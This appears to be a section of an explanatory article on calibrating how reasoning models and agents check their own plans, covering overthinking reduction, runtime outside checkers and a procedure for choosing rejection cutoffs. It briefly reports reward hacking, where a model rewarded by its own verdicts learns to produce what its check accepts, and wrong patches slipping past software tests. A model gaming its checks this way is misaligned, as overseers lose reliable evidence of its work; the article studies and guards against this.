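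DASH may make a model too lenient with its own plans. If the model guesses a right answer, finds that its argument doesn't support that answer, and switches to a wrong one, DASH penalizes the switch even though doubting the guess was reasonable. On AIME 2025, the model scored 47.5% with DASH and 50.3% without it. On the easier MATH-500 problems, DASH lowered accuracy by 1.7 points compared with the untrained model. These drops may be noise, but they could also mean that the model has stopped abandoning bad approaches as well as good ones, so a developer should check for this.

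*Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models* (Wei, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that edits the traces a model learns from. The program finds the first sentence where the right answer has appeared and the model can finish cleanly, then cuts the remaining reasoning. The shortened trace scores 1, the original scores 0 if its final answer is right, and any trace with a wrong final answer scores −1.

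The three trained models used 72% to 78% as many thinking tokens as before. Average accuracy rose by 0.4 and 0.2 points for the two smaller models, and fell from 80.8% to 79.8% for the largest. Ordinary training lowered the largest model's accuracy even more, to 78.7%, so the editing may not have caused the drop to 79.8%.

The scoring favors stopping over checking further by as much as it favors a right answer over a wrong one, which strongly encourages leniency. During training, the answer key ensures that the model stops only at right answers, but in use the model has no key and may learn to stop at the first plausible answer. Wei and colleagues advise testing the model on its intended tasks before deployment, especially where extra verification matters.

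A developer without an answer key may use the model's own verdicts as the reward, but the model can then learn to produce whatever its check accepts. A low false acceptance rate before training therefore gives little assurance about the rate afterwards. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards, including several that rewarded a model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. In one of these, accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4% while the reward kept rising.

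### Running an outside check during the work

When a program can check part of the work reliably, the model doesn't have to judge it at all. Bhat, Chanda and colleagues (2026), in *interwhen*, run such programs while a model is still reasoning:

1. After every few paragraphs, the system copies the trace so far and has the copy write out its current state in a fixed format, such as the moves it has made in a maze.
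2. A program checks that state while the original trace continues.
3. If the program finds an error, the system returns to the point where it made the copy, adds an explanation of the error, and lets the model continue from there.
4. After five corrections, any further error makes the system stop and return "No solution."

The table gives Qwen3-30B's accuracy on four tasks. For the last column, the same model wrote four complete solutions and then acted as a critic to choose one.

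| Task | What the program checks | Plain reasoning | With the program | With the model as critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | moves and turns | 88.5% | 98.6% | 88.6% |
| Maps | claims about positions | 74.7% | 87.5% | 74.9% |
| Hardest logic puzzles | fit with the clues | 79.2% | 89.6% | 70.3% |
| Verifiable code | whether the code compiles | 56.1% | 71.6% | 56.6% |

The program increased the number of tokens by at most 53%, while the critic method used about four times as many as plain reasoning. Choosing with the critic barely improved results on three tasks and worsened them on the logic puzzles.

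The model still has to use what the program finds. QwQ-32B, another reasoning model, improved only from 85.8% to 87.8% on the mazes. The program can also interrupt correct reasoning. In a logic puzzle, a model may assume something false to show that it leads to a contradiction, and a program that checks the current state could flag the assumption as an error.

Outside checkers also have thresholds. According to Gupta and Joshi, programs that compare answers with a key mostly err by rejecting correct answers written in an unexpected format, while software tests mostly err by accepting flawed programs. In one study they review, an attacker could get a patch known to be wrong past the tests on 28.5% of the sampled coding tasks. Developers should therefore measure how often an outside checker wrongly rejects and wrongly accepts work, too.

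A program can rarely check a whole plan, but it can check parts of many plans. Before a database migration, for example, a program can confirm that a backup exists and that the new format has a field for every old one, but it can't determine whether the migration is a good idea. If the plan passes these checks, the model should consider a flaw less likely but still possible.

### A procedure for setting it

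A developer can combine these methods as follows:

1. For each type of task, estimate how much harm a false acceptance does compared with a false rejection. Include the effort of redrafting, and whether anyone can undo the plan's effects.
2. Carry out a random sample of accepted and rejected plans of each type, and measure both error rates at several cutoffs.
3. Choose the cutoff with the smallest total loss. Compare it with never rejecting and with passing every plan to a person.
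4. Cap the number of rejections per task, and decide what happens when the model reaches the cap.
5. Repeat the measurements after every change to the model, its prompt or its tools.

Suppose an agent plans both bug fixes and database migrations. Among the bug fixes, 10% of plans are flawed, and a false acceptance does twice as much harm as a false rejection. Among the migrations, 30% are flawed and the ratio is eight. To keep the example short, the check has the same error rates on both. The last two columns give the loss per 100 plans, in units of one false rejection, and all the figures are invented:

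| Rule | Sound plans rejected | Flawed plans accepted | Loss, bug fixes | Loss, migrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never reject | 0% | 100% | 20 | 240 |
| Reject if doubt is above 70 | 3% | 60% | 15 | 146 |
| Reject if doubt is above 50 | 10% | 35% | 16 | 91 |
| Reject if doubt is above 30 | 25% | 15% | 26 | 54 |
| Reject everything | 100% | 0% | 90 | 70 |

The best cutoff is 70 for bug fixes and 30 for migrations. Using 50 for both would raise the combined loss from 68 to 107. If no cutoff did better than never rejecting, the developer should switch the check off or find a better check.

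The measured error rates can also help set the cap on consecutive rejections. At these cutoffs, the agent rejects about 7% of its bug-fix plans and 43% of its migration plans. If the drafts are independent, it would reject two bug-fix plans in a row in about one task in 220, and five migration plans in a row in about one task in 70. With a cap of two for bug fixes and five for migrations, the agent would therefore rarely reach the cap by chance. More likely, it has misread the task, or its check rejects plans for something no plan can avoid.

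An agent fixing a bug on a separate copy of the code can go ahead with the plan that raised the least doubt, but an agent doing a migration should stop and ask a person.

Repeating the measurements takes an old set of plans and a new one. Scoring the old set again shows whether the check itself has changed, for example because someone reworded the prompt. Only the new set shows whether the model now makes fewer mistakes, or mistakes that are harder to see. Gupta and Joshi similarly recommend measuring a checker's errors on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training.

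Suppose a new model reduces the share of flawed migration plans from 30% to 5%. If the check works as well as before, the best cutoff rises from 30 to 50 and gives a loss of 24, compared with 40 for accepting every plan. But if the remaining flaws are harder to detect, so that the check accepts 40%, 65% and 85% of flawed plans at the three cutoffs, the smallest possible loss is 36, barely better than accepting every plan. The developer would then gain more from improving the check than from changing the cutoff.
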